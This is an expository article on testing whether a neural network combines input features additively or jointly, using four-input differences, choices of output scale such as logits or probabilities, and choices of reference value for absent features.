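# Testing whether a neural network combines its input features additively or jointly, using blank and unseen inputs

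## What it means for a network to combine features additively or jointly

A trained neural network is a function that takes an input made up of several features and returns one or more numbers, such as a predicted house price or a score for the class "cat". A feature is any part of the input that an experimenter can vary or replace by itself, such as a column of a table, a word, a region of an image, or sometimes a whole image. A network combines features additively when each one adds its own amount to the output, whatever values the others have, and jointly when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the word "not" has little effect on the sentiment of a film review by itself, but a large effect in front of "bad". *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) traces the study of such joint effects to the 1920s and the two-way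 analysis of variance, a method for splitting the variation in an outcome between two factors and their combination.

In symbols, a function f of the features x₁ to x_d is additive if it has the form

f(x₁, …, x_d) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where c is a constant and each term depends on one feature only. The terms can have any shape. The function 1 + a² + sin b is additive although neither of its curves is a straight line, so additivity is a much weaker condition than linearity. It is also relative to what one counts as a feature. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study networks that generate images, for example of two moving balls, and they treat both coordinates of a ball as one block. As long as the balls do not overlap, the image is one picture per ball, added up. A picture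 of a single ball is not the sum of a horizontal part and a vertical part, so the same network can be additive in the balls and not additive in the four coordinates.

The opposite of additivity is interaction, or joint combination. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two features as interacting if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, the function is the sum of a part that leaves out x₁ and a part that leaves out x₂. The same function can combine some groups of features additively and others jointly. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), an example from Tsang, Cheng and Liu, x₁ interacts with x₂ but not with x₃, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ interact as a trio. A trio can interact only if every pair inside it does, so a function with no interacting pairs is fully additive.

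### The four-input difference

Take two features, a and b, that are each either 0 or 1, and compare two rules.

| a | b | 1 + 2a + 3b | 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The reference value, which replaces a feature when an experimenter removes it, is 0 here. The standalone effect of a is f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), the change in output when a goes from 0 to 1 while b stays at its reference value. This is 3 − 1 = 2 under both rules. The in-context effect of a is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), the drop in output when an experimenter removes a from the full input. This is 6 − 4 = 2 under 1 + 2a + 3b, and 10 − 4 = 6 under the rule with the product term.

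The four-input difference uses all four rows:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

The interaction, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0), is 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 for the additive rule and 10 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 4, the coefficient of ab, for the joint rule. Regrouped as [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] − [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)], it is the in-context effect of a minus its standalone effect, which for the joint rule is 6 − 2 = 4. The terms can also be grouped around b, whose in-context effect is 10 − 3 = 7 and whose standalone effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The difference is again 4, so the interaction belongs to the pair rather than to either feature.

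When the input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output of the joint rule rises by 9. The two standalone effects add up to 5 because they miss the interaction, and the two in-context effects add up to 13 because they count it twice. The rise equals the standalone effects plus the four-input difference, 2 + 3 + 4. A method that removes one feature at a time from the full input, as occlusion methods for images do, therefore mixes a feature's own contribution with its share in joint contributions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort existing explanation methods partly by this distinction, calling the standalone effect the "pure effect" and the in-context effect the "full effect". In one of their examples, the two have opposite signs. A language model fine-tuned to score film reviews received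 the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the score when every other word was absent and raised it in the full sentence, where the pairs "bad" with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable" both had strong positive interactions.

With more than two features, one can test whether a single feature interacts with all the others taken together. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does this for models of tabular data. The four inputs are then the input under study, a second row of data, and the two inputs made by swapping feature i between them. If the model is additive in feature i, the difference is zero for every second row.

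A nonzero difference shows that two features interact, but not how. Oh points to two logical rules that produce the same interaction value for opposite reasons. The first is OR, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, at the input (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0). Switching a on alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and removing a from the full input changes nothing because b is still on. The difference is 0 − 1 = −1. The second is AND, which outputs 1 only if both features are 1, at the input (1, 0) with the reference (0, 1). Putting a = 1 into the reference gives (1, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1, while removing a from the input gives (0, 0) and changes nothing. The difference is again −1. In the input, a is redundant under OR because b is already on, whereas under AND it has no effect because b is off. The two cases differ in the effect of moving b alone from its reference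 value to its input value, which is 1 under OR and 0 under AND. Oh bases a set of labels on these three effects, including "amplified", "redundant", "gated" and "reversed". In tests on functions with known logic, interaction values alone never distinguished redundancy from gating, while the labels identified both in about three cases out of four.

Recent papers use the same calculation under different names. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) calls it a mixed finite difference and averages its size over many pairs of inputs and references. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, takes a "mixed second difference" of the learned reward with each feature set to 0.9 and to 0.1, and calls it the conjunctive effect.

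### When zero differences amount to additivity

An additive function always has a four-input difference of zero. The converse also holds, on one condition, and Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, states the equivalence as Proposition 1. The condition is that the inputs form a full grid: if a value is possible for one feature, it is possible together with every combination of values of the others. Write D_i(x, r) for the four-input difference between inputs x and r with feature i on one side and all other features on the other:

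D_i(x, r) = f(x) − f(x with feature i from r) − f(r with feature i from x) + f(r).

The proposition is that f is additive exactly when D_i(x, r) = 0 for every x, every r and every feature i.

If f is additive, D_i is zero because all the terms cancel when we substitute the sum for f. The constant appears four times, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The term for feature i contributes f_i(x_i) − f_i(r_i) − f_i(x_i) + f_i(r_i), which is zero. The term for any other feature j contributes f_j(x_j) − f_j(x_j) − f_j(r_j) + f_j(r_j), which is also zero.

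For the other direction, suppose all the differences are zero, and pick any one input c as a fixed reference. Setting r = c in D_i(x, r) = 0 and moving two terms across gives

f(x) − f(x with feature i from c) = f(c with feature i from x) − f(c).

On the left stands the drop in output when an experimenter replaces feature i of x by its reference value. The right side contains no feature of x except x_i. So the drop depends on x_i alone, whatever the rest of the input looks like; call it g_i(x_i). Now start at x and replace the features one after another. Replacing x₁ by c₁ lowers the output by g₁(x₁). Replacing x₂ by c₂ in the new input lowers it by g₂(x₂), and it makes no difference that feature 1 has already changed. After d replacements the input is c. Adding the drops back up gives

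f(x) = f(c) + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

which is the additive form. The full grid matters because the half-replaced inputs along the way have to be legitimate inputs too.

Additivity requires the difference to be zero for every choice of values. For example, let a take the values 0, 1 and 2, let b be 0 or 1, and consider a(a − 1)b. With a at 0 and 1, all four outputs are 0 and so is the difference, but with a at 0 and 2 the difference is 2. Not every pair of inputs has to be checked, because the proof compares each input only with the one reference c. For two features with m and n values, (m − 1)(n − 1) differences against that reference are enough. A pair of binary features needs only one, which is why a single zero settled the case of 1 + 2a + 3b, and two features with ten values each need 81. Continuous features have infinitely many values, so no finite set of checks covers them.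 A single difference clearly larger than rounding error refutes additivity on the grid tested, while any number of zeros supports it only for the inputs tried. Di Cecco, who also uses the quantity as a penalty in training, notes that an estimate from random samples cannot certify exact additivity.

### Why derivatives can miss an interaction

For a smooth function f, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b measures how fast the slope in a changes as b changes. On a rectangular domain, it is zero everywhere exactly when a and b do not interact. Friedman and Popescu use this derivative to define interaction between numeric features and use finite differences for categorical ones. Integrating the mixed derivative over a rectangle gives the four-input difference at its corners.

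Many networks are not smooth because their hidden units apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and its output is a flat plane over each. For example, the unit f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a and b between 0 and 1, outputs 0 below the line a + b = 1 and a + b − 1 above it. Both pieces are additive, so the mixed derivative is zero on each. The mixed derivative does not exist on the line itself, but the line has no area, so a derivative taken at a randomly chosen point will miss the interaction with probability one. On binary inputs the unit computes AND, with f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, so the four-input difference is 1.

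Dividing the square into quarters shows where the interaction occurs. Between 0 and 0.5 in both features, the function is flat and the difference is 0. Between 0.5 and 1 in both features, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the difference is also 0, although the line a + b = 1 touches that quarter at a corner. Each of the other two quarters has a difference of 0.5. The joint behaviour comes entirely from rectangles that lie on both sides of this line, so an experimenter who used 0.5 as the reference value for both features would have found no interaction at (1, 1).

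Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that methods based on the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, fail to detect any interaction in ReLU networks. To fix this, they replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a rounded version of the same curve, and then accumulate second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead blurs the whole network with a Gaussian. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, still has to smooth the ReLU before it can use the Hessian. The Hessian can also miss interactions where the output is flat. Janizek and colleagues use a network to represent XOR, with a high output when exactly one of two features is on. Its output is flat around each of the four inputs, so the Hessian there is zero although the features interact. The four-input difference for XOR is 0 − 1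 − 1 + 0 = −2, and computing it takes four evaluations of the network and no derivatives.

ReLU also shows that whether a function is additive can depend on which inputs are considered. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives ReLU(a + b) as an example of an interaction. This holds if each feature can be −1 or 1, because the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and no plane passes through all four points. If each feature can only be 0 or 1, the sum is never negative, so the unit returns a + b and the features combine additively.

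Outputs still need to be compared when the network's wiring is known, because the wiring shows only which features could interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that features in a feedforward network can interact only if their paths meet at some hidden unit, but features whose paths meet may still not interact in the output. For example, the network ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) has two hidden units that both mix a with b, yet its output is always a + b. Friedman and Popescu give the same warning about models made of if-then rules, where the interactions from several two-variable rules can cancel out.

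### What follows from additivity

An additive function can be understood one feature at a time. If the output is plotted against a with b held fixed, changing b moves the curve up or down but does not change its shape. In 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab, where a and b interact, the slope in a is 2 when b is 0, 6 when b is 1 and −2 when b is −1. Di Cecco observes that the one-feature plots practitioners draw from ordinary networks are also made with the other features held fixed, and that when features interact, the shape of a plot depends partly on the values those other features happened to have.

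The same separation means that some questions about a network take much less computation to answer. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features that, once fixed, guarantees a classification however the remaining features vary within given limits. In an additive network, one can calculate the most that varying each feature could lower the score, then free the least harmful features first, stopping before their combined worst case uses up the margin. The number of queries to a verification program, which proves bounds on a network's output, grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the search can require exponentially many queries once the terms of the sum may each involve several features, even if the number of features per term stays below a fixed constant.

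A small example from the same paper shows the source of the difficulty. A score is the sum of two terms that share a feature x₂. When x₂ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3; when x₂ is 1, they are 3 and −2. The score is 1 in both cases, so the classification does not change. Adding the worst value of each term separately gives −4, which is impossible because x₂ cannot be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. The paper still finds efficient methods for networks whose interactions are few and overlap little.

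Additivity also determines the output for untried combinations of features. If the difference is zero, any three of the four outputs determine the fourth: f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0), which for 1 + 2a + 3b is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. Lachapelle and colleagues prove a result of this type for their image generators. After training on images in which the two balls are never both high, an additive generator can still produce the image with both balls high, because it has learned each ball's part separately. They call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

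An additive network cannot learn some tasks. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes a task in which a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. A model that only adds up one value per component cannot fit even the training examples. A joint rule is sometimes correct, so finding an interaction in a network is not evidence of a fault.

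### Blanks, unseen values and unseen combinations

To compute a four-input difference, an experimenter has to replace each feature with something. Three kinds of replacement are common, and they test different things. Suppose the features are colour and shape, and a network's training images contain red circles, blue circles and red squares.

A blank is a placeholder meant to represent an absent feature, such as a zero vector, a black patch, or a special token that marks a masked word. Using blanks gives the standalone effect its most natural interpretation, which is what a feature does when no others are present. But the network computes with the placeholder as it does with any other input, so a different placeholder can give a different result.

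An unseen value is a feature value that never occurred in training, such as green. Training did not determine the network's response to green, so the output for a green circle may be arbitrary. The network can still combine color and shape additively, because the four-input difference is zero if the output gap between a green square and a green circle equals the gap between a red square and a red circle.

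The blue square is an unseen combination because blue and square each occurred in training, but never together. The table above fits this case if a = 1 stands for blue and b = 1 for square. The training examples are then the rows with outputs 1, 3 and 4. The rules 1 + 2a + 3b and 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab both produce these outputs, so a network that fits them perfectly could follow either rule, or neither. Its output for the blue square, whether 6, 10 or something else, shows how this particular network extrapolates, but not whether the extrapolation is correct, since the training examples are compatible with both rules.

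The probes also differ in how many of their four inputs are unfamiliar. With blanks for both features, three of the four contain a placeholder. With green against red, two contain the new colour. With the blue square, the other three inputs all come from training, so any departure from the additive prediction concerns that one image. In real data, an attempt to remove a feature can also create an unseen combination. Oh notes, as do Fumagalli and colleagues, that even when replacement values come from actual records, mixing the features of two records can produce inputs unlike anything in the data. For example, combining one customer's age with another's mortgage may produce a ten-year-old with a mortgage.

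## Choosing the output on which to judge additivity

A classifier's last layer computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. With two classes, this amounts to applying the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the difference z between the two logits. The probabilities determine the predicted label and the loss, which training is meant to minimise. An experimenter can compute the four-input difference for any of these outputs, and it can be zero for one but not for another.

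Suppose that z is −4 when features a and b are both absent, and that each of them adds 2.

| Output | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Four-input difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference z | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability σ(z) | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The same four runs of the same network show no interaction when judged on z, a positive one when judged on the probability, and a negative one when judged on the logarithm of the probability. The sigmoid is nearly flat at −4 and steepest at 0, so the second step of 2 raises the probability much more than the first. The logarithm of the sigmoid flattens out as z rises, so the second step raises it less than the first. The interaction in probability also depends on the starting point. It is −0.28 if z runs through 0, 2, 2 and 4 instead, and zero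 if z runs through −2, 0, 0 and 2.

The problem also arises in regression networks. Suppose a network predicts a price and returns 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the four inputs. The difference is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. But a doubles the price and b triples it, so the difference in logarithms is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. The additive rule 1 + 2a + 3b, with outputs 1, 3, 4 and 6, has a difference of 0 before taking logarithms and −0.69 after.

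### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which the probability of a correct response falls faster over time in one condition than in another. This does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the response probability only reflects the quality of the stored information, and the curve connecting the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves, all rising. When he used them to translate the results back into quality of information, two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

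An interaction is removable if rescaling the output with some increasing function g makes the four-input difference of g(output) zero. For two binary features a and b, this is possible exactly when each feature's effect has the same sign for both values of the other. The rule 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab meets this condition. Its outputs are 1, 3, 4 and 10, and a scale that maps them to 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the features additive, since 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0.

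Exclusive-or, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, cannot be made additive by any rescaling g that keeps the outputs in order, because a raises the output when b is off and lowers it when b is on. Additivity would require g(0) + g(0) = g(1) + g(1), which is impossible if g(1) is greater than g(0). Such reversals are the strongest evidence of joint combination that four outputs can give. The word "but" in the film review that Fumagalli and colleagues examined is an example from a real network.

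*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a borderline class, in which one feature has no effect for one value of the other. AND is an example, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. No monotone scale removes this interaction, provided the tied outputs are exactly equal. In human data, a tie may only mean that the task was too hard or too easy for a small effect to show. A network's ReLU units can output exactly zero, so a tie in a logit may be real, but two probabilities that both round to 0.000 may come from very different logits.

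A nonzero interaction is removable exactly when, for each feature, it is smaller in size than the sum of that feature's standalone and in-context effects. For 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab, the interaction is 4 and the sums are 2 + 6 = 8 for a and 3 + 7 = 10 for b, so the interaction is removable. This agrees with the argument in *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable.

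Most interactions that researchers report seem to be removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, and classed four of them as nonremovable. When they gave a questionnaire to 100 psychology students and faculty members, only four recognised that a removable interaction was removable.

Removability is limited evidence, partly because it depends on which inputs the experimenter tried. If b = −1 is added to the test, the effect of a in 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab reverses at that value, and rescaling can no longer remove the interaction. A successful rescaling also doesn't prove that the network combines its inputs additively. Birnbaum (1982) points out that a rule that multiplies its factors can be rescaled to additivity, as the prices above show.

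### Double cancellation

When each feature has three or more values, the order of the outputs allows a stricter test. It comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out in 1964. Given a table of outputs, with one feature's values as rows and the other's as columns, the theory asks whether any monotone scale exists on which every entry is a row amount plus a column amount. Loftus gives this example:

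| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

One requirement, which extends the rule about reversals, is that the rows must rank in the same order in every column, and the columns in the same order in every row. This table satisfies it. The other requirement is double cancellation. If r2 (the entry in row r and column 2) is greater than q3, and q1 is greater than p2, then r1 must be greater than p3.

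To see why, suppose an additive scale exists, with row amounts R, Q and P and column amounts C₁, C₂ and C₃. The two premises then read

R + C₂ > Q + C₃ and Q + C₁ > P + C₂.

Adding them puts Q and C₂ on both sides. These terms cancel, leaving R + C₁ > P + C₃, which is the claim about r1 and p3.

In the table, r2 = 0.70 exceeds q3 = 0.65, and q1 = 0.45 exceeds p2 = 0.35, so an additive scale can exist only if r1 exceeds p3. This condition holds, since r1 = 0.50 and p3 = 0.40. One additive scale replaces the values 0.10, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.90 with 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which keeps their order. Row r becomes 6, 8, 9, row q becomes 4, 6, 7, and row p becomes 0, 2, 3. In every column, row r is now 2 above row q, and row q is 4 above row p.

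If p3 is 0.55 instead of 0.40, the rows and columns keep their order, so a scale can still remove the interaction in any two-by-two part of the table taken alone. But r1 = 0.50 is now less than p3, so double cancellation fails and no single scale can remove all the interactions at once. A three-by-three table can therefore show joint combination that no four of its outputs would establish.

Loftus notes that larger tables contain more of these tests, one for every choice of three rows and three columns, so a four-by-four table has 16 and a five-by-five has 100. Larger tables must also satisfy conditions with longer chains of inequalities. A computer can look for the row and column amounts directly, because each comparison between two entries is a linear inequality in those amounts. Noise has limited the use of the theory in psychology. A fixed network returns the same output for the same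 input, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness, so the order of its outputs is much easier to establish.

### Logits and logit differences

The logit is the natural output on which to test additivity because in most networks it is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so it is additive in the features if those values are. However, a single logit is partly arbitrary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, even if that number varies with the input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to show that the gradients of logits can take any form without affecting the loss. Interactions can be changed in the same way. If a and b are two features, adding 5ab to every logit of an additive network gives each logit an interaction of 5 but leaves all the probabilities the same.

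Training does not constrain this common part to be simple. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a robust classifier. An experimenter who tested brightness as a feature on one logit might therefore measure an effect that is irrelevant to the prediction.

Subtracting one class's logit from another's removes the part common to both. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so it can be interpreted without reference to the network. When there is no obvious rival class, one can subtract the mean over all classes, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) does for its importance scores.

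The choice of rival class changes what is being explained. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, gives an example in which explaining a network's raw score for "passenger car" gives a different answer from explaining a log-likelihood ratio, because evidence for "locomotive" lowers the probability of "passenger car". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) is a guide to experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model to another. In it, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any damage to the model may raise the logit difference by weakening the wrong answer, which can look like support for the right one. They advise checking the two answers separately, but trust the logit difference most where measures disagree.

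There is evidence that the log-odds scale often suits language models. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) modelled the log-odds between two answers as a sum of one term for each interchangeable part of the prompt. On held-out prompts, this sum explained a median of about 75% of the variation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of a vector added to the model's hidden activations. A formula that adds the effects of the two in log-odds predicted held-out probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98. In probability, the same formula produces sudden changes, and the number of examples needed to tip the model's behaviour depends on the strength of the vector.

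Some models complicate the choice by applying a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) describes a soft cap that replaces z with s·tanh(z/s), which keeps every logit between −s and s. With s = 30, the additive values 0, 20, 20 and 40 become 0, 17.5, 17.5 and 26.1, and their four-input difference falls from 0 to −8.9. For such models, an experimenter has to record whether the logits were taken before or after the cap.

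### Probability

Probability is the right scale when the question is about consequences. A hospital that wants to know how many more patients a classifier will flag when two symptoms occur together needs differences in probability, because differences in logits don't translate into numbers of patients. Probability is much weaker evidence of how the network combines its inputs. It is bounded by 0 and 1, and Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list scales with a floor and a ceiling among the common sources of interactions that appear or disappear depending on the scale used.

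When a probability is already near 1, a second feature can barely raise it. Suppose two features each add 100 to a logit that starts at 0. To within rounding, the probability is 0.5 with neither feature and 1 with either or both, so their joint effect is 0.5 less than the sum of their separate effects. The features look redundant although they add perfectly in the logit. Similarly, when a probability is near 0, a harmful feature can barely lower it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the language model GPT-2 small involved in completing sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the right name. Two known components work against the right answer. When the researchers altered the prompts by swapping names, they detected both components using the logit difference but only one using probability.

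With three or more classes, the softmax can even reverse the direction of a feature's effect. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) traces these interactions to the denominator, which combines the scores of all classes. *ECSEL* (2026) shows that a small change in a feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average change over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. That average depends on the other features.

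For example, let the logits for cat, dog and horse start at 0, −4 and 0. Feature a adds 1 to cat and 2 to dog, and feature b adds 6 to dog. Every logit is additive, and so is the difference between any two logits. Without feature b, feature a raises the probability of cat from 0.50 to 0.71, because dog is too unlikely for its larger gain to matter. With feature b, dog is the most likely class and gains more from feature a than cat does, so the probability of cat falls from 0.11 to 0.05. No monotone rescaling of this probability can remove the reversal. A reversal in a class probability therefore does not show that the logits interact, and the experimenter needs to check the logit differences.

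### Loss and accuracy

The usual loss for a classifier is minus the log-probability of the correct class. *The Z-loss* (2016) writes it as minus the correct logit plus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits. The first term is additive whenever the logits are, but the second generally is not. Loss suits questions about how much information the features give the network about the correct class, and it requires a known label. It follows the logit difference closely when the network is badly wrong, but flattens out as the network becomes certain of the correct class. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, which changes the log-probability by only 0.01 but increases the log-odds by 9.2.

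Accuracy records only whether the top-scoring class is correct, so it can hide an interaction in the logits. For example, logit differences of 1, 2, 2 and 9 in favour of the right answer contain an interaction of 6, but the network is correct all four times, so the interaction in accuracy is zero. Accuracy can also show an interaction when the logit differences are additive. The additive values −4, −1, −1 and 2 give wrong, wrong, wrong and right, which looks like AND, and −1, 2, 2 and 5 give wrong, right, right and right, which looks like OR.

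*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) favors the logit difference over an accuracy-based measure for judging interventions on a model. In the task it studies, the correct name's logit is higher by about 3.5 on average, so an intervention could remove most of that difference without changing the answer. Averaging accuracy over many inputs makes it change more smoothly but does not recover the lost information, so comparisons of accuracy with and without an image have the same problem. Domingue (2022) found that fitting an ordinary linear model to right-or-wrong outcomes produces "catastrophic levels of bias and false discovery" in estimates of interactions.

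### Fixing the scale in advance

A removable interaction can appear, vanish or change sign depending on the scale, so an experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the results can often determine the conclusion. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale and the classes to compare before the test. The best default is the logit difference between two named classes for questions about how a classifier combines its features, and probability for questions about decisions or risks. For a network that predicts a positive quantity such as a price, the raw output is reasonable if "no interaction" should mean adding fixed amounts, and its logarithm is reasonable if it should mean multiplying by fixed factors.

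Results can be reported on a second scale without running the network again. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. Logits show when a component pushes an answer down, which the softmax can hide, while probabilities allow comparison between models whose logits differ in size. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend computing several measures and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. Publishing the four outputs as well as their difference lets readers try other scales and see whether either feature's effect reverses.

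## Choosing what stands in for an absent feature

The four-input difference requires the network's output without a feature, but most networks cannot run with a feature missing. A network for a table with ten columns needs ten numbers, and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. Experimenters usually keep the same network and replace the feature's value with another. If they instead trained a second network without the feature, it would be a different function, and comparing the two would not show how the first one combines its inputs.

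Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the value standing in for an absent feature can be ambiguous. It has to be a value the network accepts as input, so it may also occur in real data. In a column that counts a customer's past loan defaults, a zero means the customer has none, which is favorable information. If an experimenter enters a zero there to mean "unknown", the network receives the same number and computes the same output.

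### How the result depends on the reference

Let f(a, b) = ab, and let c and d be the reference values for a and b. The four-input difference is

f(a, b) − f(a, d) − f(c, b) + f(c, d) = ab − ad − cb + cd = (a − c)(b − d).

At a = 2 and b = 3, four choices of reference give the following results.

| c | d | Standalone effect of a | Standalone effect of b | Four-input difference | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
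| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | −6 | 6 |

The function and the input are the same in every row. With zeros as references, the whole change comes from the interaction. With c = 2 and d = 0, the whole change seems to come from b, and with c = 4 the interaction is negative. Adding linear terms to the function changes the standalone effects but not the interaction. For a product term with coefficient β, Fumagalli and colleagues give the interaction as β(a − c)(b − d).

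When c = 2, the difference is zero because c equals a's own value, so the replacement changes nothing. A reference therefore has to differ from the value under test. The average income, for example, is a poor reference for a customer who earns about the average.

An additive function gives a difference of zero with every reference, so results that vary with the reference indicate interaction. However, a nonzero difference refutes additivity only for a set of inputs that includes the reference. If the reference is a special placeholder, the network might still be additive on all real data and combine features jointly only when the placeholder is present.

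### Fixed replacements

Zero is the most common stand-in for an absent feature. Ancona and colleagues call this choice "reasonable, although arbitrary", because an all-zero input often produces an output close to zero. Each layer of a typical network computes a weighted sum, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function such as ReLU. If all the biases are zero and the function maps zero to zero, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class. Real networks have nonzero biases, but these often change that output only slightly.

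The meaning of a zero depends on how the data were scaled. In the same paper, pixel values in the images of handwritten digits range from −1 for the background to 1 for a pen stroke, so a zero is a mid-grey that is neither. If each column of a table has had its mean subtracted, a zero represents that column's mean. A language model represents each word by a vector of numbers, and the zero vector usually corresponds to no word.

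The mean lies within the feature's normal range, but it may be a value that never occurs. If half the customers own a house, the mean of that column is 0.5. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses a similar reference for DNA, setting every position to 30% A, 20% C, 20% G and 30% T. These are the average frequencies in its simulated sequences, but no real sequence has such a mixture at any position. The paper also tries shuffled sequences as references.

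In language models, a mask token or a padding token can also stand in for an absent feature. Some models are trained with mask tokens in place of hidden words, while padding tokens fill short inputs up to a common length. The argument for using a mask token instead of a zero vector is that the network has learned to process it. This argument is weaker if the model was later trained on complete sentences. It is also weaker for a padding token placed in the middle of a sentence if padding appeared only at the end during training. Any placeholder can also distort the prediction by its presence, an effect known as missingness bias.

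Because language models accept inputs of different lengths, an experimenter can also delete a word. Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "bad" leaves "The film was not", which is unusual. Deletion also moves every later word forward by one place, brings new words next to each other and leaves fewer words for the model to attend to. The four inputs then differ in length and word positions as well as in the words under study, and any of these could contribute to the measured difference.

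The remaining fixed choice is another real value, such as "good" in place of "bad". All four inputs can then consist of familiar parts, and the result has a clear meaning. It shows how the effect of switching from one value to the other depends on the second feature. A different pair of values may give a different result.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained a small recurrent network to recognise correctly nested strings of round and square brackets. It reached 100% accuracy, so each bracket should interact with its partner. They then scored how highly each interaction-detection method ranked these pairs, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. The Shapley interaction index, which averages the four-input difference for a pair over many selections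 of the other brackets, scored 0.56 when zeros replaced the missing brackets and 1.00 when the same bracket of the other type did, such as "[" for "(".

A two-bracket string shows why the second reference works so well. If the network outputs 1 for a correct string and 0 for an incorrect one, it outputs 1 for "()", 0 for "(]" and "[)", and 1 for "[]", so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The test uses only symbols the network has seen. But choosing this reference required knowing the rules of the language.

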